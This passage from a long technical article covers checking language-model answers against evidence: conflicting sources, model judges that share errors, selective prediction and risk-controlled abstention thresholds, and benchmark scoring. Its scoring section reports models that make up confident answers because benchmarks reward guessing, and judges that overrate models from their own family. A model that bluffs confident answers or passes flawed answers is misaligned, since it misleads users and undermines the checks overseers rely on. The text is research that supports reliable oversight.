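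SIEVES measures a mixture of warrant and confidence. Correctness has the largest weight, so an answer that seems likely to be right can pass with a poor crop. Unlike Twin Worlds, SIEVES leaves the evidence unchanged, so it can measure how well a crop supports an answer but not whether the answer depended on the crop.

### When the sources disagree

All of these checks are harder when the documents conflict. In *When Evidence Conflicts*, Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026) studied this with 920 yes-or-no health questions. Each came with two web pages, one supporting the correct answer and one contradicting it. They gave six small open-weight models neither page, one page or both, and averaged the results.

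| Pages provided | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 82.4% |
| Correct page only | 91.6% |
| Incorrect page only | 42.5% |
| Both, correct page first | 82.5% |
| Both, incorrect page first | 71.4% |

The last two rows contain the same evidence, but accuracy differs by 11 percentage points. Reversing the order of the pages changed between 11.4% and 25.2% of the answers, depending on the model. When asked whether exercise can lower cholesterol, Qwen3-8B answered "yes" with the correct page first and "no" with the incorrect page first, and its confidence rounded to 100% both times.

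The models had to choose "yes" or "no", so the experiment shows how they settle a conflict, not whether they would report one. If an operator's standard ranks the two pages equally, the oracle should abstain whichever page comes first. It could ask the model twice, reversing the pages the second time, and abstain if the answer changes. But on average the answer stayed the same for 81% of the questions, so this test would miss most of the conflicts. The oracle could instead check for disagreement directly by comparing the claim with each page separately and keeping the scores for support and contradiction apart, since high scores for both mean that the sources disagree.

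Han and colleagues instead trained a detector to recognise answers that are confidently wrong, and combined its score with the model's confidence. When the incorrect page came first and the system answered about half of the questions, this raised accuracy by an average of 10.4 points over confidence alone. When the system was given only the incorrect page, the gain was 20.4 points. These gains may not carry over to real systems, because Han and colleagues trained a separate detector for each arrangement of pages, and a real system isn't told which page is incorrect or whether it comes first.

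### Larger models and extra roles

An operator who wants a better oracle could use a larger model, ask the same model several times, or divide the work among several roles. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues compared these options in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), using 300 claims from AVeriTeC, a dataset of real claims that professional fact-checkers assessed. For each claim, every system received the same passages, usually eight, which mixed the fact-checkers' evidence with passages written for other claims. The possible verdicts were "supported", "refuted", "conflicting evidence" and "not enough information".

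The version with several roles is called the Tribunal. Two roles propose quotations for or against the claim, and ordinary code confirms that each quotation appears in the passages. An auditor then decides what each quotation shows, without being shown the other roles' interpretations. The code derives the verdict from the findings the auditor confirms, and abstains if there are none.

In the table, a definite verdict is anything other than "not enough information" or an abstention. Model sizes are in billions of parameters (B).

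| System | Correct verdicts, out of 300 | Definite verdicts | Wrong definite verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B, asked once | 186 | 203 | 50 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B, asked once | 156 | 146 | 28 |
| Gemma 4 31B, asked once | 157 | 159 | 38 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, majority of five votes | 196 | 212 | 49 |
| Tribunal, 9B in every role | 164 | 166 | 36 |
| Tribunal, 9B with a 27B auditor | 153 | 149 | 31 |

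The small model gave more correct verdicts than the larger ones, and voting gave more than the Tribunal at a similar cost. The larger models did worse mainly because they often abstained. For example, one claim named two men who had gone to prison for throwing bacon at a mosque, and a passage described the crime and the sentences without naming the men. The 9B model accepted the passage as support, as the fact-checkers had, while the 27B model answered that there was not enough information.

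For an oracle's operator, the 27B model is better than the 9B model if false acceptance is much worse than false abstention, because it made 28 wrong definite verdicts and the 9B model made 50. The 27B model was also more cautious when Pavlíček and colleagues removed the fact-checkers' evidence and left only passages about other claims. It still gave a definite verdict on 21 of the 300 claims, and the 9B model did so on 43. The Tribunal gave a definite verdict on 25 claims with a 27B auditor and on 38 with a 9B auditor.

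The Tribunal's results depended mostly on the auditor, so it was in effect a second judge that read one quotation at a time. Replacing the 9B auditor with the 27B one, or the reverse, changed whether the verdict was correct on about a fifth of the claims. Changing the model in the other roles did so on 8% to 10% of them, about as much as shuffling the passages did.

These results come from compressed open-weight models with their reasoning mode switched off. Pavlíček and colleagues also developed the instructions using the 9B model, which may have given it an advantage. The study is therefore weak evidence about the strongest current models, but it shows that using a larger model or a more elaborate procedure doesn't always produce a better oracle.

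### Should one language model check another?

Using one language model to check another's answer may seem odd if the first can't be trusted, because the second can misread a document, accept an invented citation or share the first model's false assumptions. Its approval may then repeat the first model's mistake. Critics of this practice prefer ordinary software wherever a question has an exact answer, such as whether a citation exists or a quotation appears in the source. If the software makes an error, an engineer can trace it to a particular rule.

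The counterargument is that fixed rules miss more problems, because they catch only those that someone anticipated. In the test without the fact-checkers' evidence, one claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. The Tribunal found a passage in an unrelated news story about a prank website called React 365 and treated it as refuting the claim. The code correctly confirmed that the quotation was genuine, but recognising that it was irrelevant required judgement. The 27B auditor got this right and the 9B auditor got it wrong.

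Rules can also block good evidence. Another claim was that tourism makes up 24% of Kenya's economy, but three passages put the figure between 8.2% and 10.9%. Three of the models refuted the claim when asked directly. Every version of the Tribunal abstained, because a rule allowed figures to be compared only over a period stated in the claim, and this claim didn't state one.

It therefore makes sense to have software check that the sources and quotations are genuine, and a model judge whether they support the answer. The answerer and the oracle could still make the same mistakes.

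### Errors that models share

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistake. In one collection of 71 models answering multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the three wrong options would have agreed 33% of the time. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even when different companies had made them.

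When a language model judges another model's answers against its own, it marks any mistake they share as correct. Kim and colleagues found that such judges consistently overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company.

The models in these multiple-choice tests answered without documents. An oracle has the evidence, which might make its mistakes more independent of the answerer's. The fact-checking study gives only limited support for this. When the Tribunal reached a definite verdict and both it and a single judge were wrong, they gave the same wrong verdict in about three out of five cases. Using an auditor from a different company didn't reduce the overlap. The 27B Qwen model and Gemma made more similar errors than the two Qwen models did, although many of these errors were due to excessive caution, which wouldn't cause an oracle to release a false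 answer.

### How many of the released answers have support

Even an accurate oracle can pass many unsupported answers if most of the candidates it receives are unsupported. Suppose an oracle passes 95% of supported answers and 10% of unsupported ones. The table shows what happens to 1,000 candidates from a good answerer and a poor one.

| | Good answerer | Poor answerer |
|---|---|---|
| Supported candidates | 800 | 300 |
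| Supported answers released | 760 | 285 |
| Unsupported candidates | 200 | 700 |
| Unsupported answers released | 20 | 70 |
| Share of released answers with support | 97.4% | 80.3% |

In general, if *p* is the share of candidates with support, and the oracle passes a share *s* of the supported candidates and *f* of the unsupported ones, the share of released answers with support is

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

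The oracle is the same in both columns, but about one in 40 released answers lacks support in the first column and one in five in the second. An operator can't infer the reliability of released answers from the oracle's pass rates alone. *p* may also fall after launch, for example if users ask harder questions or the search finds fewer relevant documents.

Shared errors make this worse by raising *f*. An operator might get the 10% figure by testing the oracle on wrong answers that people wrote, many of which are easy to spot. An oracle built from a model similar to the answerer is more likely to share the answerer's own mistakes. If the oracle passes 40% of those, the share of released answers that are supported falls to 90.5% for the good answerer and 50.4% for the poor one.

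Shared errors also reduce the benefit of a second oracle. If two oracles with the original pass rates made independent mistakes, 1% of unsupported answers and about 90% of supported ones would pass both. Of the poor answerer's released answers, 97.5% would then be supported. If the second oracle made exactly the same mistakes as the first, the figure would stay at 80.3%.

Kim and colleagues recommend measuring error rates separately for each pairing of a model and a judge, using questions with known answers. To do this for an oracle, the operator collects answers that the oracle's own answerer proposes, has people check them against the evidence, and counts how many unsupported answers the oracle passes. The operator should repeat the measurement after replacing either model, because the new pair may share different errors.

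## Deciding when to abstain: selective prediction

Many oracles produce a score, so someone has to choose how high it must be before the system releases an answer. Researchers have studied this choice since the 1950s, first as "classification with a reject option" and more recently as selective prediction. The theory applies to any predictor that may decline to answer, and the operator defines what counts as an error. For an evidence-checking oracle, the natural definition is a released answer that the evidence set doesn't support. Most experiments in this field instead compare each answer with a reference answer, so they count a lucky guess as correct.

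### Chow's rule

One way to set the threshold is to compare costs. Suppose that a right answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 1, and abstaining costs *c*, which lies between 0 and 1. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected cost of giving it is

*p* · 0 + (1 − *p*) · 1 = 1 − *p*

Abstaining costs *c* whatever the answer would have been. Answering is therefore at least as good as abstaining when 1 − *p* ≤ *c*, or

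*p* ≥ 1 − *c*

This is Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, who analysed the trade-off between errors and rejections in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). The rule depends only on how bad an abstention is relative to an error. If an error is 20 times as bad as an abstention, then *c* = 0.05 and the system should answer when it is at least 95% likely to be right.

Set 1 in the bridge example made "1934" about 70% likely. That is enough to answer someone settling a bet who puts *c* at 0.4, but not a historian who puts *c* at 0.1. If the penalty for abstaining is high enough, a system should always answer. With two possible answers, this is true whenever *c* is above 0.5, because the likelier answer always has a probability of at least 0.5.

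The rule requires the true probability, which a system can only estimate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of answer. Language models' estimates can be poor. For example, Ortiz's video model stayed almost as confident when it lost the second half of each video. The costs can also be hard to specify because, as Rabanser (2025) points out in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, a doctoral thesis on selective prediction, they depend on the application and on users' preferences.

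### Coverage and selective risk

An operator who can't put a price on abstaining may still know what error rate is tolerable. The aim is then to answer as many questions as possible within that limit. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, define the two quantities involved. They describe a selective classifier as a pair of functions (*f*, *g*), where *f*(*x*) is the prediction for input *x* and *g*(*x*) is the probability of releasing it. Roughly, *f* is the answerer and *g* is the oracle. Coverage is the average of *g* over all the inputs the system might receive:

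Φ(*f*, *g*) = E[*g*(*X*)]

Selective risk is the average loss on the released predictions:

*R*(*f*, *g*) = E[ℓ(*f*(*X*), *Y*) · *g*(*X*)] / Φ(*f*, *g*)

Here *Y* is the right answer, and the loss ℓ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. With a fixed threshold, *g* is either 0 or 1, so coverage is the share of questions answered and selective risk is the error rate on those questions.

Suppose an oracle ranks ten answers by confidence, and the answers at ranks 4, 8 and 10 are wrong. The table shows what happens as the operator lowers the threshold.

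| Answers released | Coverage | Wrong answers released | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30% | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | 40% | 1 | 25% |
| 5 | 50% | 1 | 20% |
| 6 | 60% | 1 | 16.7% |
| 7 | 70% | 1 | 14.3% |
| 8 | 80% | 2 | 25% |
| 9 | 90% | 2 | 22.2% |
| 10 | 100% | 3 | 30% |

A graph of these figures is a risk-coverage curve. It is jagged because each wrong answer raises the risk and each right one lowers it. An operator with a risk limit of 15% could release three answers or seven, but not four, five or six. A perfect ranking would put the three wrong answers last and keep the risk at zero up to 70% coverage. At 100% coverage, the risk is 30% regardless of the ranking.

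### Ranking and calibration

A score ranks answers well if right answers tend to get higher scores than wrong ones. The ten answers above form 21 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, and the right answer has the higher score in 16 of them, or 76%. Researchers call this percentage the AUROC. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 100%, and a random one about 50%.

Calibration is a different property. Suppose the ten scores are 0.99, 0.98 and so on down to 0.90. The average confidence is 94.5%, but only 70% of the answers are right, so the oracle is badly overconfident. The curve is unaffected, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose instead that every answer gets a score of 0.70. The oracle is perfectly calibrated, since seven of the ten are right, but any threshold releases either all the answers or none.

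Setting a threshold always requires confidence scores that rank answers well, because the ranking determines how low the risk can be at each level of coverage. The scores must also be calibrated only if the operator sets the threshold as a probability, as in Chow's rule. An operator who has questions with known answers can instead choose the threshold from the risk-coverage curve. In the overconfident example, a threshold of 0.93 gives 70% coverage and a risk of 14.3%, even though a score of 0.93 doesn't mean a 93% chance of being right.

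Recalibration often applies the same increasing function to every score. This can make the scores better match how often answers are correct, but Rabanser shows that it can't fix ranking errors, because the order stays the same. To improve the ranking, the oracle needs a different score.

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, compared several scores across eight datasets. On two collections of factual questions, the probabilities that models gave to the words of their answers predicted correctness with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Asking a model ten times and measuring how well its answers agreed gave about 0.8. But a score that ranks answers well for correctness may rank them poorly for warrant. In the Twin Worlds test, a model gave the same answer about Gareth Bale's position five times although the passage didn't contain it.

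The best score also depends on what the oracle has to decide. For systems that rank many candidates, such as possible diagnoses for a patient, *One Score, Two Decisions* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compares the top candidate's score with its lead over the runner-up. In cases of very rare disease, the top suggestion from Exomiser, a diagnostic tool that ranks genes, was right 13.3% of the time. Among the 10% of cases with the largest lead, it was right 29.0% of the time. The top candidate's score was not a reliable guide to whether the suggestion was right.

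The lead works better here because some inputs raise or lower every candidate's score, and subtraction cancels this shared change. But the shared change can also indicate whether any candidate fits. When Jiang and colleagues removed relevant documents from a collection of scientific abstracts, the lead was the worst of three signals for telling whether a relevant document remained. If a collection contains nothing about a certain bridge, a page about a similar bridge may still score far higher than the next page. An oracle may therefore need one score to choose between candidates and another to detect missing evidence.

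### A ceiling on accuracy

Even a perfect ranking can't create right answers. Suppose a system would answer a share *p* of *N* questions correctly if it never abstained, and that it releases answers to a share *c* of them. (From here on, *c* is coverage, not the cost of abstaining.) It releases *cN* answers, of which at most *pN* can be right. Its selective accuracy, the share of released answers that are right, is therefore at most

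min(1, *p* / *c*)

If a system has a base accuracy of 0.6 and answers 90% of questions, its accuracy on those questions can be at most 0.6 / 0.9, or 66.7%. To reach 90% accuracy, it can answer at most 66.7% of questions (also 0.6 / 0.9), and reaching that limit requires ranking every correct answer above every incorrect one.

Jiang and colleagues recommend checking this ceiling before comparing confidence scores. They gave eight small open-weight language models descriptions of patients with very rare diseases, and the best model put the right disease first in 4.6% of cases. If a hospital accepted that model's first suggestion for a tenth of these patients, at most 46% of the accepted suggestions could be right, so no confidence score could reach a target of 50% accuracy. The larger models were right in 15.8% to 22.4% of cases, so the ceiling did not rule out that target for them.

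The same bound gives a minimum abstention rate. If the base error rate is μ and the operator's limit is α, with μ above α, the system must abstain on at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of the questions. Kotte calculated this for five open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. On the Natural Questions dataset their average error rate was 80.4%, so meeting a 10% limit would mean abstaining on at least 78.2% of the questions.

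The bound applies when the oracle only releases or withholds the answers it receives. A better answerer or a search for more documents can raise *p*, which raises the ceiling.

### Thresholds with a guarantee

The risk on a sample of questions is only an estimate of the risk in use. An operator who tries many thresholds and picks the most generous one that seems to meet the limit will often pick one that did well by luck. Risk-controlled methods correct for this. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, developed one for neural networks that lets the user set the acceptable risk. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, apply the idea to question answering:

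1. Collect calibration questions, which have known answers and resemble those that users will ask. Run the system on them, and record each answer's score and whether it is wrong.
2. For each candidate threshold, count the answers it would release and how many of them are wrong.
3. Calculate an upper bound on the true error rate at that threshold.
4. Among the thresholds whose bound is within the limit, choose the one that releases the most answers. If there is none, report that the limit is unattainable.

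Suppose a threshold releases 1,000 calibration answers, of which 50 are wrong. The observed error rate is 5%. Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple upper bound that holds with probability 1 − γ:

observed rate + √(ln(1/γ) / 2*n*)

With *n* = 1,000 and γ = 0.05, the bound is 8.9%. The Clopper–Pearson method, which uses the exact binomial distribution, gives about 6.3%. A threshold with these results would meet a 7% limit under Clopper–Pearson but not under the first bound.

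Testing more thresholds makes it more likely that an unsafe one passes by chance. To keep the overall chance of failure at δ with *K* thresholds, the operator can test each one at the stricter level δ/*K*. Dong and Shinnou prove their guarantee for this procedure, with the list of thresholds fixed in advance. The proof doesn't fully cover their experiments, in which they tested every observed score at the full δ and kept the largest one that passed, even if smaller ones had failed. They justify this by assuming that risk changes almost steadily with the threshold, but it can rise and fall irregularly, as in the ten-answer example.

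The results were still mostly good. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, the model Qwen2.5-14B got 16.8% of its answers wrong without abstaining. With a 5% error limit and the Clopper–Pearson bound, it answered 66.1% of the questions, with an average error rate of 4.4%. With a 10% limit, it answered 86.5% and got 9.2% of those wrong.

Dong and Shinnou randomly split the questions into calibration and test sets 100 times. At the 5% limit, the older model Vicuna-13B, which got 34.7% wrong without abstention, obtained a threshold in only 14 trials, and its average error rate in those trials was 5.5%. This doesn't by itself contradict the guarantee, which limits how often the whole procedure returns a bad threshold and counts trials that return none as successes. But when a model can barely meet the limit, thresholds rarely pass, and those that do may pass by luck.

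### What the guarantee covers

This kind of guarantee applies to the average error rate over many questions like those in the calibration set, not to any particular answer. Suppose a system releases 900 answers about bridges and 100 about medicines. If 9 of the bridge answers and 36 of the medicine answers are wrong, the overall error rate is 4.5%, within a 5% limit. But someone who asks about a medicine has a 36% chance of getting a wrong answer. This illustrates Jülich's objection to answers backed only by a track record.

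Conformal prediction also gives a guarantee that holds on average. It uses the calibration questions to set a cut-off for how poorly an answer may fit, then returns every candidate within it. If the operator chooses a 90% level, the set will contain the right answer for at least 90% of questions on average. Rabanser notes that a system can abstain when the set is empty or too large. In the bridge example, a set containing 1934, 1935 and 1936 would be a reason to abstain.

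This guarantee covers all questions, including those on which the system abstains. Suppose the sets contain the right answer for 90 of 100 questions, and the system answers only the 50 questions whose set has a single member. All ten failures could be among those 50, in which case 20% of the released answers would be wrong. An operator who wants to limit errors among released answers therefore needs a method designed to do that.

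### How many answers people must check

Strict limits require a lot of data. Suppose an operator wants 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of released answers are wrong. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of finding no errors in *n* released answers would be 0.99ⁿ. The operator needs this chance to be at most 5%:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

People must therefore check 299 released answers and find no errors. If they find one, they must check 473 in total. Because only released answers count, a system with 30% coverage needs about 1,000 calibration questions to produce 299.

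Even a good system may fail this test. One with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of giving 299 answers without a mistake. In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) call the chance of obtaining a guarantee its availability, as distinct from its validity. They call the guarantee a certificate, but it applies to a threshold, whereas Jülich's certificates each apply to a single answer.

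An operator could avoid the problem with medicines by requiring a separate guarantee for each subject. The table shows how many released answers each subject would then need for an 80% chance of success, if the limit is 10% and the chance that any guarantee is wrong must stay below 5%.

| Groups | True error rate | Released answers needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 179 |
| 5 | 5% | 287 |
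| 50 | 5% | 450 |
| 500 | 5% | 600 |
| 50 | 9% | 13,407 |

The number of groups matters less than how close the true error rate is to the limit. Still, 50 groups that each need 450 checked answers require 22,500 in total. Merging groups reduces that total but can hide differences the operator wanted to see. In one of Priye and colleagues' tests, on requests to a conversational assistant, coverage fell by 17 to 25 percentage points when groups could be merged only within the same type of task.

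### When no threshold passes

Guarantees were rare when Kotte tested six open-weight models on answering factual questions, classification and extracting data from text. With error limits of 20% or lower, the strongest of three bounds gave a guarantee in only 80 of 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and limit. The weakest, based on Hoeffding's inequality, gave a guarantee in 51 combinations. On the main test set, the error rate stayed within the limit at every guaranteed threshold. Using a stronger bound helped somewhat, but the main obstacle was that most models made too many errors. Even with a limit of 40%, only 13% of the combinations for factual questions obtained a guarantee.

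Methods can also fail by being too generous. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample to an earlier method, Linear Expectation Constraints (LEC). LEC keeps a running total over the released calibration answers. With an error-rate limit of α, each right answer lowers the total by α and each wrong one raises it by 1 − α, so the total is negative exactly when the observed error rate is below α. LEC picks the largest threshold at which the total is −1 or less.

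Because the total goes up and down, the largest passing threshold may have passed by luck. Wang and colleagues built a case with 25 calibration questions and a limit of 20%, and calculated that LEC's true error rate would be 20.8%. The excess is small, but it shows that LEC's guarantee doesn't hold in general.

Their replacement starts from a threshold shown to be safe on separate data and relaxes it only by an amount they can prove acceptable, which makes it cautious. With an error limit of 20% on CommonsenseQA, Qwen2.5-32B answered 77.5% of the questions and got 7.8% of those wrong. With LEC, it answered almost all of them, and its error rate of 16.0% was still within the limit. On the trivia dataset TriviaQA, the smaller Qwen2.5-7B answered only 0.4% of the questions with the new method. With LEC, it answered 34.7%, with an error rate of 19.9%.

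An older method, Learn then Test, also answered more questions than the replacement in 51 of 60 comparisons, though its guarantee takes a different form. The counterexample is therefore more useful to operators than the new method. Wang and colleagues also stress that failing to obtain a guarantee doesn't show that a system is unsafe, because there may be too little data or the proof may be too conservative.

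### Learning without any mistakes

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) studies learners that may abstain but may not make mistakes, whereas risk-controlled methods tolerate some wrong answers. At each step, the learner receives a question and either answers or replies "I don't know". If it abstains, it then sees the true answer, possibly with noise. A run fails if any answer the learner gives is off by more than a tolerance ε. The probability of a failed run must be at most δ, and the number of abstentions must stay below a fixed bound.

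In one of their examples, a bar has *n* regular customers. One of them, the instigator, starts a fight whenever he is there, unless another customer, the peacemaker, is there too. The learner doesn't know who these two are, and has to predict whether a given group of customers will fight.

With ten customers there are 10 × 9 = 90 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker. The learner keeps a list of the pairs that fit everything it has seen. If all of them imply the same outcome for tonight's group, it predicts that outcome. Otherwise it abstains, observes what happens, and crosses off every pair that implied the wrong outcome. Each abstention eliminates at least one pair and the true pair always remains, so the learner abstains at most 89 times. A learner that memorised the result for each group might have to abstain 1,024 times, once for every possible group.

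This closely resembles the entailment standard for evidence, because the learner answers only if the answer is the same in every situation compatible with what it has observed. The guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the questions, so future questions need not resemble past ones, but the true rule must be on the learner's list from the start.

Never being wrong can require an enormous number of abstentions. Suppose the answer to a question is "yes" only if every condition on some unknown list holds, and *n* conditions might be on the list. A learner that may guess "no" when unsure makes at most *n* + 1 mistakes, while one that may never be wrong can need on the order of 2^(*n*/2) abstentions. For 40 conditions, that is at most 41 mistakes compared with roughly a million abstentions.

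El-Yaniv and Wiener found a similar tradeoff for learners that train on a fixed set of examples and must then make no errors. The best strategy is again to answer only when every rule that fits the examples agrees. Coverage approaches 100% as the number of examples grows if the set of possible rules is finite, but there may be no guaranteed coverage if it is infinite. In one case they give, the rule is just a straight boundary between two classes, yet any learner that must never err has to reject every input.

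Nobody can list all the rules that a language model might need to answer open-ended questions, so these guarantees don't carry over to chatbots. An oracle can come closer to the guarantees in a narrow domain where experts can list every possible rule. These learners also depend on receiving the right answer after they abstain, which a deployed oracle rarely does.

### When the questions change

Guarantees from calibration data assume that future questions come from the same distribution. Kotte tested cases where this assumption fails by setting thresholds on one dataset and using them on another, for example from TriviaQA to Natural Questions. The error rate among released answers exceeded the 10% limit in 14 of 16 tests. The models' base error rates on the new datasets were at least 40%, so even with a perfect ranking, they would have had to abstain on at least a third of the questions to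 meet the limit.

A change in the mix of requests is easier to correct for than some other changes, provided the operator knows how the mix has changed. Priye and colleagues studied a system that sorts users' requests by intent. Its target was 90% precision, meaning that at least 90% of its released results should be right. When requests outside its scope rose to 30% of the total, precision fell to 75.3%. Giving such requests more weight in the calibration data raised precision to 93.5%, but coverage fell to 45.5%.

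Reweighting old examples doesn't help when the requests look the same but the right responses have changed. Suppose a records office starts entering the year a bridge was completed in the field for the year it opened. The questions and records look as they did before, so the operator needs newly checked answers. In Priye and colleagues' test, new labels restored precision after a 5% change of this kind, but coverage fell by roughly half. After a 10% change, the recalibrated system abstained on everything. Monitoring was also slow. When 2.5% of outcomes changed, it detected the change within 2,000 checks only 11.3% of the time.

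An operator can also keep updating the guarantee while the system runs. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) describes an upper bound on selective risk over a window of recent questions, which stays valid however often the operator checks it. The paper combines this bound with a minimum coverage so that a system can't meet its risk limit by abstaining on nearly everything.

In Kotte's tests, continuously updating the threshold worked reliably only when the method learned whether withheld answers, as well as released ones, were right. A method that learned only about released answers exceeded the limit in 14 of the 16 tests. A second method, which learned about both, abstained whenever it couldn't guarantee the limit and never exceeded it. Where the limit was achievable, it answered 65% to 97% of the questions.

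Kotte proves that tuning can't fix the first method's failure. If a system learns only whether the answers it releases are right, and the questions can change in any way, it can't guarantee the limit at all times unless it never answers, because it would have to release a new kind of answer to find out whether such answers are right. An operator who wants a guarantee that holds through such changes therefore needs people, or some other reliable check, to assess withheld answers as well as released ones.

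## Scoring a system that may abstain

Operators can set a threshold to suit their own users, but developers mostly judge models by their scores on public benchmarks. Most benchmarks give "I don't know" a zero, the same as a wrong answer. In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues argue that this is a large part of why language models still make up answers despite so much work on the problem. They developed the argument further in their 2026 paper in *Nature*.

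### Why guessing never loses

If a benchmark gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, a model's expected score on a question is *p*, its probability of being right, if it answers and 0 if it abstains. Answering therefore raises the expected score even when *p* is only 1%, and never lowers it. Retrieval doesn't remove this incentive, because a model can still gain by guessing when its search finds nothing useful.

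Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four influential leaderboards in mid-2025 to find out how common such scoring is. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The nine included multiple-choice tests, the programming benchmark SWE-bench, where a proposed fix either passes its tests or fails, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. The tenth, WildBench, uses language models to give replies to real users a mark out of 10. Under its marking guide, a fair reply with problems such as factual errors gets a 5 or 6, and one that doesn't help the user gets a 3 or 4, so admitting ignorance could score less than making something up.

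The survey shows what these benchmarks reward, but it doesn't measure how much hallucination the scoring causes. A comparison in the 2026 paper shows how accuracy can favour the less reliable model. Kalai and colleagues gave two OpenAI models the 4,326 short factual questions in SimpleQA. o4-mini ranked first by accuracy, with 20.6% right, but it got 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and only 20.8% wrong, because it abstained on the rest.

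### A penalty for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks choose a threshold *t*, state it in the question, and score answers as follows:

- 1 point for a right answer
- 0 for "I don't know"
- −*t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong answer

A model with probability *p* of being right then expects this score from answering:

*p* − (1 − *p*) · *t*/(1 − *t*)

Multiplying the expected score by 1 − *t*, which is positive, gives *p*(1 − *t*) − (1 − *p*)*t*, or *p* − *t*. Answering therefore has a positive expected score exactly when the model's chance of being right, *p*, exceeds the threshold, *t*. This is Chow's rule with a loss of 1 − *t* for abstaining. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 for a threshold of 0.5, 3 for 0.75 (the 2025 paper misprints this as 2) and 9 for 0.9.

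A benchmark can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving 1 point for a right answer, *t* for abstaining and 0 for an error. If *t* is 0.75, a model should guess only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

Examiners have long used negative marking, as in India's engineering entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT. They tell students about the penalty beforehand, whereas most earlier research on hallucination applied penalties without telling the model. Kalai and colleagues call a question with a stated penalty an "open rubric". They argue that stating the penalty makes comparisons fairer, because a good model can guess when there is no penalty for errors and abstain when the penalty is high. If the penalty is hidden, a model has to pick one level of caution, which will suit some penalties and not others.

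They acknowledge a drawback in their proposal. People rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before it answers, so a model that does well with open rubrics might still misjudge unstated stakes.

### The same two systems under different scores

Suppose two systems take a test of 100 questions. System A answers all of them and gets 60 right. System B answers 60, gets 54 right, and abstains on the other 40. The table shows their total scores under different penalties.

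| Threshold *t* | Penalty per error | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 54 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 20 | 48 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −60 | 36 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −300 | 0 |

A scores higher only in the first row, which is ordinary accuracy. If *L* is the penalty, the systems tie when 60 − 40*L* = 54 − 6*L*, which gives *L* = 6/34, or about 0.18. The corresponding threshold is 0.15.

If A and B give the same answers to the 60 questions that B attempts, A gets 6 of the other 40 right, or 15%. This explains the threshold, because those 40 answers are worth giving only to someone who would act on an answer with a 15% chance of being right.

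In the last row, B's six errors cancel out all 54 of its right answers. A user with such strict requirements would do just as well with a system that never answers.

### Averaging over every threshold

Any single penalty favours systems whose level of caution suits it. In *BAS*, Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) average over all thresholds instead of choosing one penalty. Their Behavioral Alignment Score requires the model to report a confidence *s* with each answer.

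Imagine a crowd of users whose thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each user accepts the answer if *s* is at least as high as their own threshold *t*. They then gain 1 if the answer is right and lose *t*/(1 − *t*) if it is wrong. Everyone else ignores the answer and scores 0. The average over the crowd is an integral from 0 to *s*:

- **Right answer:** ∫₀ˢ 1 d*t* = *s*
- **Wrong answer:** ∫₀ˢ −*t*/(1 − *t*) d*t* = *s* + ln(1 − *s*)

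BAS is the mean of these values over all questions, and it rewards honest confidence. If the true probability of being right is *p*, the expected score is *s* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *s*). Its derivative with respect to *s*, 1 − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *s*), is zero only when *s* = *p*, so reporting any other confidence lowers the expected score.

Suppose A and B report a confidence of 0.9 with every answer, and B's abstentions count as a confidence of 0. A then scores −0.02 and B scores 0.40. A could raise its score to 0.23 by reporting 0.6, which is how often it is right. Reporting 0.99 would lower its score to −0.85.

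The penalty for a wrong answer rises with confidence, from 1.4 points at 0.9 to 8.2 at 0.9999, and is infinite at 1. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026), which applies BAS to AI agents, notes that a single near-certain error can dominate the score. The result of a short test may therefore depend on whether a model writes 99.9% or 99.99%, a difference few users would care about.

Wu and colleagues tested twelve models, all of them now old. On SimpleQA, every model scored below zero, from −0.48 for DeepSeek-R1 to −3.86 for GPT-4o-mini. A model that always reported zero confidence would have outscored them all. On multiple-choice medical questions, every model scored above zero.

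BAS also separated models that looked alike on other measures. Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium both got about 20% of the SimpleQA questions right, with similar calibration errors and risk-coverage curves. Llama scored −2.97 on BAS and Mistral scored −1.26, because Llama assigned near-certain confidence to more of its wrong answers.

Recalibrating Llama's confidence on questions with known answers raised its score to 0.02. Llama was right 19% of the time, and a model that attached a confidence of 0.19 to every answer would also score about 0.02. Recalibration removed Llama's overconfidence, but its confidence values still did little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

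### Scoring all the options

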